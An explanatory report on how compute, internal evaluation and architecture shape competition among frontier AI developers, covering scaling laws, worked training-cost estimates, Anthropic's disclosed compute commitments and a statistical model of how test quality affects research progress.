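# Compute access and internal evaluation quality as competitive factors in frontier AI development

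## Compute, evaluation and architecture in the making of a frontier model

A frontier developer is an organisation whose best AI model is at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Epoch AI, an independent research institute, tracks the five largest in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026): OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. These companies build large language models, which are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). Further training teaches the models to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. The companies compete on computing power (compute), on evaluation, which is their ability to measure whether a change makes a model better, and on research ideas, including new architectures. An architecture is the structure of a network, as distinct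 from its size, data and training method.

Views differ on how far compute, internal evaluation and architecture each explain which developer leads. One view is that the developer with the most compute leads, because running experiments, training models and serving users all require it. Another is that the developer with the best internal evaluation leads, because compute used on the wrong change is wasted. A third credits architecture and other research ideas, which let one developer get more from the same chips than its rivals. Sceptics of all three hold that no advantage lasts, since competitors soon copy the ideas, buy the chips or build the tests.

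### From first experiments to release

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes its models together with their data, code and training logs, so outsiders can follow a model's development from start to finish. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models, the larger of which has 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. That is small compared with a frontier model, but the stages of development are much the same.

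Evaluation comes in before the developer has used much compute, because the work starts with small experiments. The team could not try every idea at full size, so it trained models of at most 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using less than a thousandth of the computation of the final run. Models this small score no better than chance on many tests of mathematics, programming and multiple-choice knowledge, so a useful idea and a useless one can get the same score. Ettinger and colleagues therefore used a proxy measure, recording how much probability a small model gave to the correct written answer, per byte of text. That number starts to change well before the model can produce the answer itself. They also used 23,000 scores from 70 published models to group tests that rank models similarly, and they dropped tests too noisy to guide a decision.

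The experiments produce a recipe that specifies the architecture, data mix, model size and training settings. The Olmo team developed its recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, then applied it at 32 billion. In three of every four layers of Olmo 3, attention covers only the most recent 4,096 tokens, which keeps down the cost of running the finished model.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek went much further in this direction. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, a network made of many sub-networks, only a few of which process any given token. Its largest version has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active at a time. For texts of a million tokens, a new way of compressing the record of earlier text cuts the computation per token to 27% of what the previous model, V3.2, needed. A smaller version, V4-Flash, has 13 billion active parameters against V3.2's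 37 billion. It still beats V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's internal tests of the two models before fine-tuning, though it does worse on several, including one programming test (56.8 against 63.9). DeepSeek credits improvements in architecture, data and training methods, but it changed all three at once, so the comparison cannot show how much the architecture contributed.

The final training run comes next and produces the released model. It usually happens only once because of the cost, so a mistake in the recipe is expensive. Olmo 3's main training took about 47 days, first on 512 Nvidia H100 chips and then on 1,024. Large runs also go wrong in ways that small ones do not. DeepSeek's error rate kept spiking during training. The team traced the spikes to the expert layers and suppressed them with two techniques, though it says it does not fully understand how the techniques work.

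The next stage includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Evaluation is now part of training, so a grader that rewards the wrong behaviour makes the model more likely to repeat it. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all. For tasks without a checkable answer, the model graded attempts against written criteria. Theory offers little guidance at this stage, as Ettinger and colleagues admit, so developers try several settings and compare the results. For one step, the Olmo team ran four versions in parallel for 36 hours, on 256 chips each, then spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and checking the results. After the release, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another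 21 days and got a better model, Olmo 3.1.

In his 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Nathan Lambert, a core contributor to Olmo 3, makes the strong claim that every training decision, from the data mix to which version to release, rests on benchmark numbers. He says laboratories work to improve about 50 priority tests and want their internal tests to have statistical power, meaning less noise when they compare two training runs. This testing also uses compute, and a thorough run of a modern suite of long tasks can cost more than $100,000.

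After release, the developer serves users through inference, which means running the trained model to produce output. The model's architecture largely determines how much each answer costs, and the supply of chips limits how many answers the developer can sell.

### How much compute a training run takes

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a given model. A simple rule estimates it:

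training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the factor of six comes from. When the network reads a token, each parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations and so adds four. The rule leaves out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which is small unless the texts are very long. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains. DeepSeek's largest V4 model was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its 49 billion active parameters imply roughly 10^25 FLOP. Counting all 1.6 trillion parameters would give more than thirty times that.

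Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If a developer has 10,000 H100s, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, together they perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second and finish the run in 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days. At two dollars per chip-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues assume, the run costs a little over $8 million.

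Chips sustain well below their rated speed in training because they spend much of their time waiting for memory and for one another. Large training runs typically reach 30–50% of the rated speed, according to Epoch AI. Olmo 3's larger model processed 1,960 tokens per second on each chip, which by the rule of six is about 3.8 × 10^14 FLOP per second, close to the figure in the example. At that pace, 1,024 chips would have finished the first 5.5 trillion tokens in 32 days, but with crashes and other engineering problems the work took the equivalent of about 40. Epoch AI estimates that one of the largest runs, SpaceXAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some eighty times as much as the example.

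### What more compute buys

Kaplan and colleagues also found that a language model's error falls smoothly as parameters, data and compute grow, and that it depends only weakly on details such as how deep or wide the network is. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

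L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting text. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms are the extra loss from a finite network and from finite training. The researchers estimated A, B, α and β from their experiments. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputed the precision of those estimates.

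Both penalties shrink as N and D grow, but with diminishing returns, so each improvement takes more compute than the last one of the same size. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Lowering it by another 11% takes another tenfold increase, and halving it takes about a millionfold increase.

The two groups disagreed about how to divide compute between model size and training data. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues advised making the model 5.5 times larger and the data 1.8 times larger, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues advised roughly tripling both. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU,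 an exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Better measurement had produced a stronger model from the same compute, and Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the older advice partly to experiments that used one fixed training schedule and many very small models.

Their result became a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio minimises loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of serving the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that developers often go well past it to get a smaller model that is cheap to run. Olmo 3's larger model was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter.

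The fitted constants apply to one training recipe, and a better architecture or better data changes them. Researchers express such an improvement in terms of compute, as a compute-equivalent gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) applied this measure to enhancements that developers add after the main training, by finding how much more training compute a model needs to perform as well without them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function f(C), where the improved method needs compute C/f(C) to match the old method's performance with compute C. If f is 3 at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the improved method needs 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the 17-day run in the example takes about six days.

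The gain f is a function because it can change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Their models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so their conclusions about frontier scale are extrapolations. Many smaller changes they tested gave about the same gain at every size they tried. Still, a developer who measures f in a small experiment cannot assume that it will hold in the final run, and a large part of the purpose of internal evaluation is to find out which gains do.

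### Where a developer's compute goes

A developer uses compute for the final training run, other research, and serving users. The other research covers experiments, generating synthetic training data, and models that are never released. Reinforcement learning and testing also involve running a model to produce output, but they count as research rather than serving users. Research compute is the total for the final run and other research. Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that most research compute goes to work other than final runs. The $8 million in the worked example is therefore the price of one run and a poor guide to the cost of developing a model.

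Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. It estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. A chip serving users cannot run experiments at the same time, so allocating more compute to users leaves less for research.

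To compare companies that use different chips, Epoch AI converts each company's stock into H100-equivalents, based on the chips' rated 8-bit operations per second. By that measure, OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. The 10,000 chips in the example would be less than 1% of that total.

### What it means to lead

A developer can lead by having the best score on a single test or on a broader index of capabilities, such as Epoch AI's. Scores are the easiest evidence for outsiders to collect, but they are less reliable than they appear. Lambert reports that repeating the same test on the same model typically moved the result by 0.25 to 1.5 points, and advises treating a one-point gap between two companies' announced scores as noise. Scores also depend on the software around the model. On one puzzle environment, Anthropic's Claude Opus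 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a hand-built set of supporting tools.

A developer can also compete by having the best product. Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026 with almost the same headline scores. In Lambert's view, users found that the two differed in how convenient they were, how well they suited the users' work, and how they behaved over long tasks.

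The third meaning is earliest release, or being first to make a given level of capability available, so a lead is measured in time. DeepSeek estimated from standard reasoning tests that its largest V4 model trailed the best models by about three to six months. The company's estimate compares only released models, so it leaves out any that rivals had finished but kept in-house.

The winner can depend on which of these meanings is used. A company with the best score may lack the chips to serve everyone who wants its model, and lose customers to a rival with a slightly weaker model and enough chips. A rival that matches today's best score in four months has shown that it could reach that score, but it has taken the lead only if the other company has released nothing better in the meantime.

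## The case that access to compute decides who leads

People who hold this view describe a feedback loop. A developer with more chips can train larger models, test more ideas and serve more customers. Revenue from those customers pays for more chips, and researchers who want chips for their own projects join developers that have them, so a small early advantage can grow. OpenAI made this case to its investors in an April 2026 memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". Anthropic described its own dependence on compute that October, in the prospectus for its public share offering.

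### From more chips to better models

The most familiar part of the argument concerns the final training run. With twice as many chips, a developer can finish a given run in roughly half the time, or do a run twice as large in the same time. The scaling laws predict that the larger run will produce a better model, but only a slightly better one if the lead in compute is modest. By Kaplan and colleagues' estimate, doubling compute lowers the loss by about 3.4%, and a third more compute lowers it by about 1.5%.

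The need for experiments is a stronger reason to think compute decides who leads. Most research compute goes to work other than final training runs, so a developer that gets more chips will probably use many of them for that work. The Olmo team compared four versions of one training step in 36 hours, which would have taken six days with a quarter of the chips. More chips also let a developer test an idea on a larger model, which lowers the risk of adopting a change whose benefit disappears at full size.

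More compute lets a developer run more experiments, and the resulting improvements compound. Suppose one idea in twenty improves a model, and each improvement cuts the compute needed for a given result by 5%. A developer that tests twenty ideas a month finds about twelve improvements in a year and then needs 54% of the original compute. A rival with twice the chips tests forty ideas a month, finds about 24 improvements, and needs 29%. The rival then has twice the hardware and gets nearly twice as much out of each chip. This calculation assumes that the two companies have equally good ideas, can tell equally well which ones work, and do not copy each other. People who think that evaluation or research ideas matter more, or that no lead lasts, reject one or more of those assumptions.

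In reinforcement learning, extra compute allows more attempts at each problem, which lets a developer train on problems that are almost too hard for its model. If every attempt fails, a pass-or-fail grader gives the training nothing to reinforce. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, and a 92% chance in 256. Synthetic data is similar, since a developer that keeps only the best tenth of its model's solutions has to generate ten for each one it keeps.

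### Serving users during a shortage

OpenAI's memo, which is mostly about customers, measures compute by the electric power a company's data centres can draw. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* made the figures public. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. It estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and would reach three to four by the end of 2026 and seven to eight by the end of 2027. OpenAI planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030 and had already identified more than eight. That plan requires growth of about 74% a year from 2025, much slower than in 2024 and 2025, when its capacity roughly tripled each year.

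OpenAI told investors that its lead was widening and that "compute is now a product constraint". It expected a company short of chips to struggle to improve its products and serve its customers, whereas OpenAI could offer its tools to hundreds of millions of people. Kim agreed, and added that Claude often went down because demand was too high.

OpenAI wrote the memo to sell investors on its heavy spending as foresight, at a time when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was publicly accusing unnamed rivals of taking reckless risks. Its figures for Anthropic are also a competitor's guesses, and other evidence about the gap is mixed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that Anthropic's reported cloud bill in 2025 was just over 40% of OpenAI's, which suggests a wider gap than the memo's 1.4 against 1.9 gigawatts, unless Anthropic expanded late in the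 year. But it also cites outside forecasts of five to six gigawatts for each company by the end of 2026, which would leave hardly any gap.

The evidence that compute limits what a developer can sell is stronger. Demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. The analyst Nick Patience cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. The survey counted subscription plan allowances as limits, and these are partly a pricing decision, so a shortage of chips may not explain the whole difference.

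Yet Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue despite having less compute, by OpenAI's account. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) compares the companies' recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026, while OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion in August. Anthropic might have sold even more with more chips, so the memo could still be right that limited capacity held Anthropic back.

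### Outbidding everyone else

A newer version of the argument is based on revenue. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), Dylan Patel (2026), founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can outbid everyone else for chips because they earn more from each one. He says compute costs about $10 million to $15 million per megawatt. OpenAI once lost money on every answer GPT-4 gave, he says, but Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt from serving its newer models.

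If the price of a megawatt rises to $25 million, a company that earns $50 million from it still makes a good profit, while one that earns $20 million has to drop out of the bidding. The winner can use the new chips to serve more customers or to train a better model, and then bid again. Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic are already taking about a third of the compute that comes online in 2026.

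Epoch AI's illustration has a similar outcome, somewhat later. It assumes that the two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. On the same assumptions, it passes half after a little over three years, in about 2029. Once the companies use most of the world's chips, however, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry builds more. Epoch AI estimates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year.

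Even a rival with its own chips may prefer to rent them out. Google designs AI chips and develops Gemini, but it also supplies compute to Anthropic. SemiAnalysis reports that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business, described selling to a competitor as a natural result of being a "platform company". Patel's argument implies that Google would make such a sale if Anthropic can pay more for a chip than Google's own researchers can show it is worth.

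The argument explains how a leader might stay ahead much better than it explains how the leader got there. Customers pay enough to produce such high earnings because they think the models are better than the alternatives, so a company needs a very good model before it can outbid anyone. Patel's $50 million is also the highest figure for chips that serve customers, and the revenue from those chips has to cover the cost of the ones used for research. Across all its compute, Anthropic took in $1.72 for each dollar it spent in the third quarter of 2026.

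### What Anthropic disclosed

That ratio comes from Anthropic's prospectus, which the company first filed on 26 October 2026 and later amended. Companies have to warn investors about risks in a prospectus and can be sued for misleading statements, so this source deserves more trust than a memo about a competitor. Anthropic told investors that its ability to develop and run frontier models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It also warned that it must compete for that compute with some of the world's largest and richest technology companies.

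Anthropic rents most of its compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it through their own AI products. They have also invested in Anthropic and buy its models. Anthropic warned that they could put their own needs first, or learn enough about its computing plans to compete with it better. It has also agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029 from SpaceX, whose SpaceXAI is another frontier developer. To depend less on these suppliers, Anthropic is starting to lease chips in data centres dedicated to its use. It also built software that moves work between four makes of chip, so it can change suppliers more easily.

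A shortage of compute is expensive, as Anthropic's quarterly accounts show. Its compute bill rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $9.9 billion in the third, or from 48% of revenue to 58% (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). About half of the third-quarter bill was for compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under Anthropic's multi-year contracts. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It blamed the loss mainly on the short-term compute and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

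The extra chips did not bring faster growth straight away. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, after rising by $6.8 billion in the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this mainly to the models, saying that customers disliked several of Anthropic's releases while OpenAI's new model impressed people. One quarter is too short to settle much, since chips used for research may not raise revenue until a later model, but it suggests that customers will not buy more just because a company has more capacity.

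Published totals for what Anthropic has promised to spend range from $276.2 billion to $900.9 billion. They differ partly because Anthropic revised its figures on 2 and 10 November, and partly because writers counted different commitments. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) counts only the minimum payments to three companies. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) starts with cloud contracts and adds chip leases. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the latest and broadest total.

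| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, due even if Anthropic leaves the capacity unused | Sean |
| At least $475 billion | Cloud purchases from Anthropic's main suppliers | Kahn |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of contracts that start in 2026 or 2027, plus $125–150 billion of capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031 | Forlini |
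| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus leases of chips | Kahn |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases in the 2 November amendment, nearly all for compute | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | The same categories in the 10 November amendment | EconoTimes |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count the same contracts several times. *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill* (Parekh, 2026) lists up to $150 billion of the $750 billion as still under negotiation. The dates matter more than the totals because people measure this race in months. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion in the year to September 2027 and expects to incur about half of the $900.9 billion by the end of 2030. Even the one-year figure is slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue.

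龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that OpenAI expects to spend about $750 billion on compute by 2030, while Anthropic has committed to $451.6 billion by then. OpenAI's figure is a forecast and Anthropic's counts only signed commitments, so the real gap is probably smaller.

Anthropic is catching up with OpenAI in current compute spending. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion in 2026. Comparing these figures slightly overstates Anthropic's position, because Anthropic's is a third-quarter rate and OpenAI's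 is a full-year total, and because Anthropic was paying extra for short-term compute. Even so, the figures cast some doubt on OpenAI's claim in April that its lead was widening.

### Chips and researchers

The last part of the loop is the claim that compute attracts talent. Researchers need chips to try their ideas, so a company can recruit them by offering access to chips. Epoch AI recounts that when Mark Zuckerberg hired researchers for Meta's new AI laboratory in 2025, he offered very high pay and promised "industry-leading levels of compute".

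Noam Shazeer's departure from Google is the best-known example of a researcher leaving over compute. Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer and later helped lead Gemini. Google had paid more than $2 billion to bring back Shazeer and part of the team from the start-up Character.ai (Axios, *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, 2026). In June 2026 Shazeer announced a move to OpenAI. That October, The Wall Street Journal reported that Shazeer had left after Google cut the computing power it allocated to a team. The story, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (2026), also describes rivals forming alliances and executives stepping in personally to decide who gets chips.

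Other reporting suggests that the complaint was common at Google. Bloomberg's *Google's Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026) reports that the company's researchers had to queue for computing resources. Tech Brew, citing CNBC, reports that researchers resented Google selling scarce compute to Anthropic and other laboratories because it held back their own projects.

A company's total compute can overstate how much its AI researchers can use. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than any other firm. But about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Google DeepMind shares the rest with services such as recommendation systems. The Shazeer case supports the narrower claim that researchers care about the chips they can use themselves, so even the company with the most compute can lose people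 over how it divides that compute.

It is also only one case, and people change jobs for many reasons. Shazeer was one of two prominent researchers to leave Google DeepMind in the same week, during a flurry of departures from several laboratories. A team's share of compute may also be partly a result of how well it was already doing. An engineer told Fortune (2026) that when something at Google performs badly, the company usually reorganises and reallocates compute to try to fix it.

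### How much of the compute goes to research

One objection is that the gigawatts in OpenAI's memo are total capacity, so a company with more chips overall could still have fewer for research.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 research took about half of OpenAI's compute and 60% of Anthropic's compute spending. If capacity divides the same way as spending, OpenAI had about 0.95 gigawatts for research out of 1.9 in total, and Anthropic had about 0.84 out of 1.4. OpenAI's lead was then 13% in research capacity, compared with 36% in total capacity. The research shares are approximate, and the one for Anthropic draws on the company's own projections, as reported by the technology news site The Information. A 13% lead is well within the uncertainty of these estimates, so they cannot show which company had more compute for research.

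Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving paying customers and $9.7 billion on compute for research and development. The $9.7 billion is probably the whole compute bill, because Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on all its compute in the second quarter and reportedly around $3 billion in the first, a total of only about $8.6 billion. If so, about a quarter of the bill went to serving paying customers, and the rest, minus the cost of serving free users, could have gone to research.

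Supporters of the compute view can answer that developers choose how to divide their chips between customers and research. A developer with a large fleet can move chips to research when it needs them, though it will lose sales or slow its service. Patel expects the leading companies to do more of this as AI takes over more of AI research. Serving customers takes chips from research now, but the revenue pays for the next order of chips, which helps research later. These points answer much of the objection over a period of years, but less of it during a shortage, when a company has to disappoint its customers or slow its research.

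### Whether the contracted compute will arrive

Much of the compute in these announcements does not exist yet. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Anthropic spent $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had also signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Other companies have to find the sites, get planning permission and grid connections, buy scarce parts and borrow the money before Anthropic can use any of the leased capacity.

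Borrowing became harder in the autumn. *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) describes growing fear and exasperation among the lenders who fund the boom. Smaller suppliers look especially exposed. According to Patience, Anthropic may end a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda after Lambda missed a lease deadline. Up to $44.6 billion contracted with the British firm Nscale depends on financing that Nscale has yet to find.

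Anthropic's amended prospectus allows an estimate of how much is at risk. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, found that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is for arrangements that depend on conditions, such as a supplier's financing, or that can be terminated. Of the $69.8 billion due by the end of September 2027, only $4.3 billion is for such arrangements. The SpaceX contracts are a nearer risk because either side can end them on 90 days' notice from early 2027. If SpaceX decided it needed the chips for its own models, Anthropic could lose them before the replacements were ready.

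Anthropic's finances look strong enough for now. It had $131 billion on hand when it filed the prospectus, by Mowshowitz's reading, and its share sale in November raised about $81 billion more. The chip designer Broadcom has also agreed to absorb losses on a $63 billion lease of its chips if Anthropic defaults, which makes it easier for banks to lend. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's example that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That seems right for the next year, but the forecast is weaker for 2028, because most of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave at short notice, while much of what it owes for compute is due regardless.

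A lasting credit squeeze would also hurt some developers more than others. In October Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that lenders had almost entirely cut off companies without large revenues from businesses other than AI data centres. Musk has a stake in this as both a supplier to Anthropic and a rival. But if he is even partly right, compute could still decide who leads, and the advantage would shift towards companies such as Google and Meta, which can pay for chips out of their advertising profits.

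## The case that internal evaluation decides who leads

A developer with twice as many chips can test twice as many ideas, but it benefits only if it can tell from its tests which ideas work. People who put evaluation first describe AI research as selection, in which a developer tries many changes to its data, training methods and architecture and keeps the ones that test well. If the tests are inaccurate, the developer adopts changes that do nothing, discards some that would have helped, and bases its next experiments on both mistakes. How much it learns from its compute depends on its internal evaluation pipeline, meaning the tests, graders, human ratings and usage measurements it uses to decide what to train and release.

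Several researchers who have worked at OpenAI hold some version of this view. Jason Wei's essay *Successful language model evals* calls good evaluations (evals) "the objective function for AI researchers", meaning the quantity their work ends up maximising. Wei thinks a key part of a team leader's job is to choose which eval to improve. Yann Dubois co-leads the OpenAI team that decides which changes go into the final run of post-training, the stage that follows the main training on text. He said in a 2026 interview (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*) that being able to measure an improvement matters at least as much as the improvement itself. He thinks researchers neglect this work because most assume that the way to improve a model is to train it more.

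Shunyu Yao's *The Second Half* (2025) explains why evaluation might matter more than it used to. Yao, then at OpenAI, argues that developers can now do well on almost any benchmark by training a large model on text, then using reinforcement learning to teach it to reason through tasks. A new method designed for one task might raise the score by 5%, while the next general model raises it by 30% without targeting that task. The same general approach also solves harder benchmarks, and does so faster each time. Yao concludes that "evaluation becomes more important than training", because the hard part is now deciding what to train for and how to recognise real progress.

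Yao's essay is about what researchers should work on, not why one company leads another. The recipe also includes scale, so someone who thinks compute decides the race could accept the whole essay and add that the developer with the most chips will carry out the recipe best. Evaluation can explain who leads only if developers also differ a good deal in how well they evaluate their models.

### What a better test is worth

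An idealised example with invented numbers shows how large the effect of such a difference could be. Suppose a developer has n candidate changes, whose true effects follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The test results and the true effects are jointly normal with correlation r, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. The developer adopts the candidate with the best result. Its average gain is:

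gain = r × σ × E[max of n]

E[max of n] is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 2.51 for 100 draws and 3.85 for 10,000. The formula holds because a candidate whose result is z standard deviations above average has an expected true effect of r × σ × z, and the winner's z averages E[max of n]. If σ is one point on some scale of capability, the gains in points are:

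| Candidates tested | r = 0.4 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Doubling r, the correlation between ideas' test scores and their true value, doubles the gain, whereas increasing the number of experiments from 100 to 10,000 raises it by only 53%. The best of 10,000 ordinary ideas is not much better than the best of 100, and a weak test often fails to find it.

A weak test also makes progress look better than it is. If each result is the true effect plus random error, the developer with the worse test sees the larger improvement on its own charts. The top-scoring candidate out of 100 appears to add 6.3 points but really adds 1.0 when r is 0.4, compared with an apparent 3.1 and a real 2.0 when r is 0.8.

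If the error is purely random, the developer can raise r from 0.4 to 0.8 by measuring each candidate about nine times and averaging the results. Even if every measurement needs a new training run, this takes much less compute than testing a hundred times as many ideas. But averaging does not reduce a systematic error, such as a grader's preference for long answers, because every repeat has the same error. To fix a systematic error, someone has to notice it and build a better test.

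The example favours evaluation in some ways. A developer with an r above about 0.65 would gain more from running a hundred times as many experiments than from better tests. At an r of 0.8, for instance, better tests can add at most 25%, because r cannot exceed 1. The normal distribution also leaves out rare breakthroughs. If most progress comes from a few enormous improvements, extra attempts are worth more than the formula implies, and a mediocre test may be good enough to detect them.

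The most important assumption is that the developer adopts only one change. That fits a choice between data mixes, since a model can have only one, but many other improvements can be combined. If a developer adopts every change whose result exceeds a fixed cut-off in standard deviations, its total gain is proportional to both r and the number of candidates. Doubling r is then worth as much as doubling the number of experiments. The earlier comparison between developers that test twenty and forty ideas a month assumed that improvements combine in this way. Real research falls between the two cases, because some improvements add up and others overlap or replace one another.

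Either way, test quality multiplies the value of the experiments, so good tests are worth more to a developer with a lot of compute. In *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, Max Niederman, Stephen Yang and Ege Erdil of Mechanize, a company that makes tests and training tasks for AI developers, reach the same conclusion from how often developers run their tests. Outsiders underestimate this, they say, because the public sees only one set of scores for each release. Erdil says the developer also had to score hundreds of checkpoints (saved versions of the model) that it never released. Neighbouring checkpoints differ so little that the developer may run each task dozens of times to tell them apart. A developer that uses that much compute to run a set of tests has little reason to save money on writing them.

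### One change of data mix, from idea to release

Suppose a developer wants to raise the share of code in its training text from 15% to 25%, hoping the model will reason better. Frontier developers do not publish their full pipelines, so the steps here combine practices that several people have described, and their order varies.

The developer first trains pairs of small models that are identical except for the data mix, and compares them on a proxy measure such as the probability they give to correct answers. Repeating this from different random starting points shows how much the scores vary by chance. Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, found that a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio predicts fairly well how useful it is for choosing a mix, though a mix that helps small models can still help large ones less than expected.

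If the new mix looks promising, the developer tries it in a larger run and tests it at several checkpoints, because one mix may start behind another and catch up later. Test scores are noisy, and some are much noisier than others. Lambert gives a standard deviation of 0.22 points on MMLU but 1.48 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so a half-point improvement would be noticeable on MMLU but not on GPQA. Averaging the scores from ten runs of LiveCodeBench, a programming test, reduced its noise to 0.29 points but took ten times the compute.

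The number of questions also matters, and Wei recommends at least 1,000. If a model can answer half of all questions of some type, its score will have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points on a random sample of 100 and about 1.6 on a sample of 1,000. A developer comparing two versions of a model can cancel much of this error by giving both the same questions.

Held-out tasks are especially important for this change. Public code may include the solutions to public programming tests, so a model trained on more of it could score higher by remembering answers. The developer searches its training data for text that overlaps with the tests and also uses tests it has never published. Wei relays computer scientist Chris Manning's suggestion to split a test into a public and a private part. If a model does much better on the public part, it has probably seen the answers.

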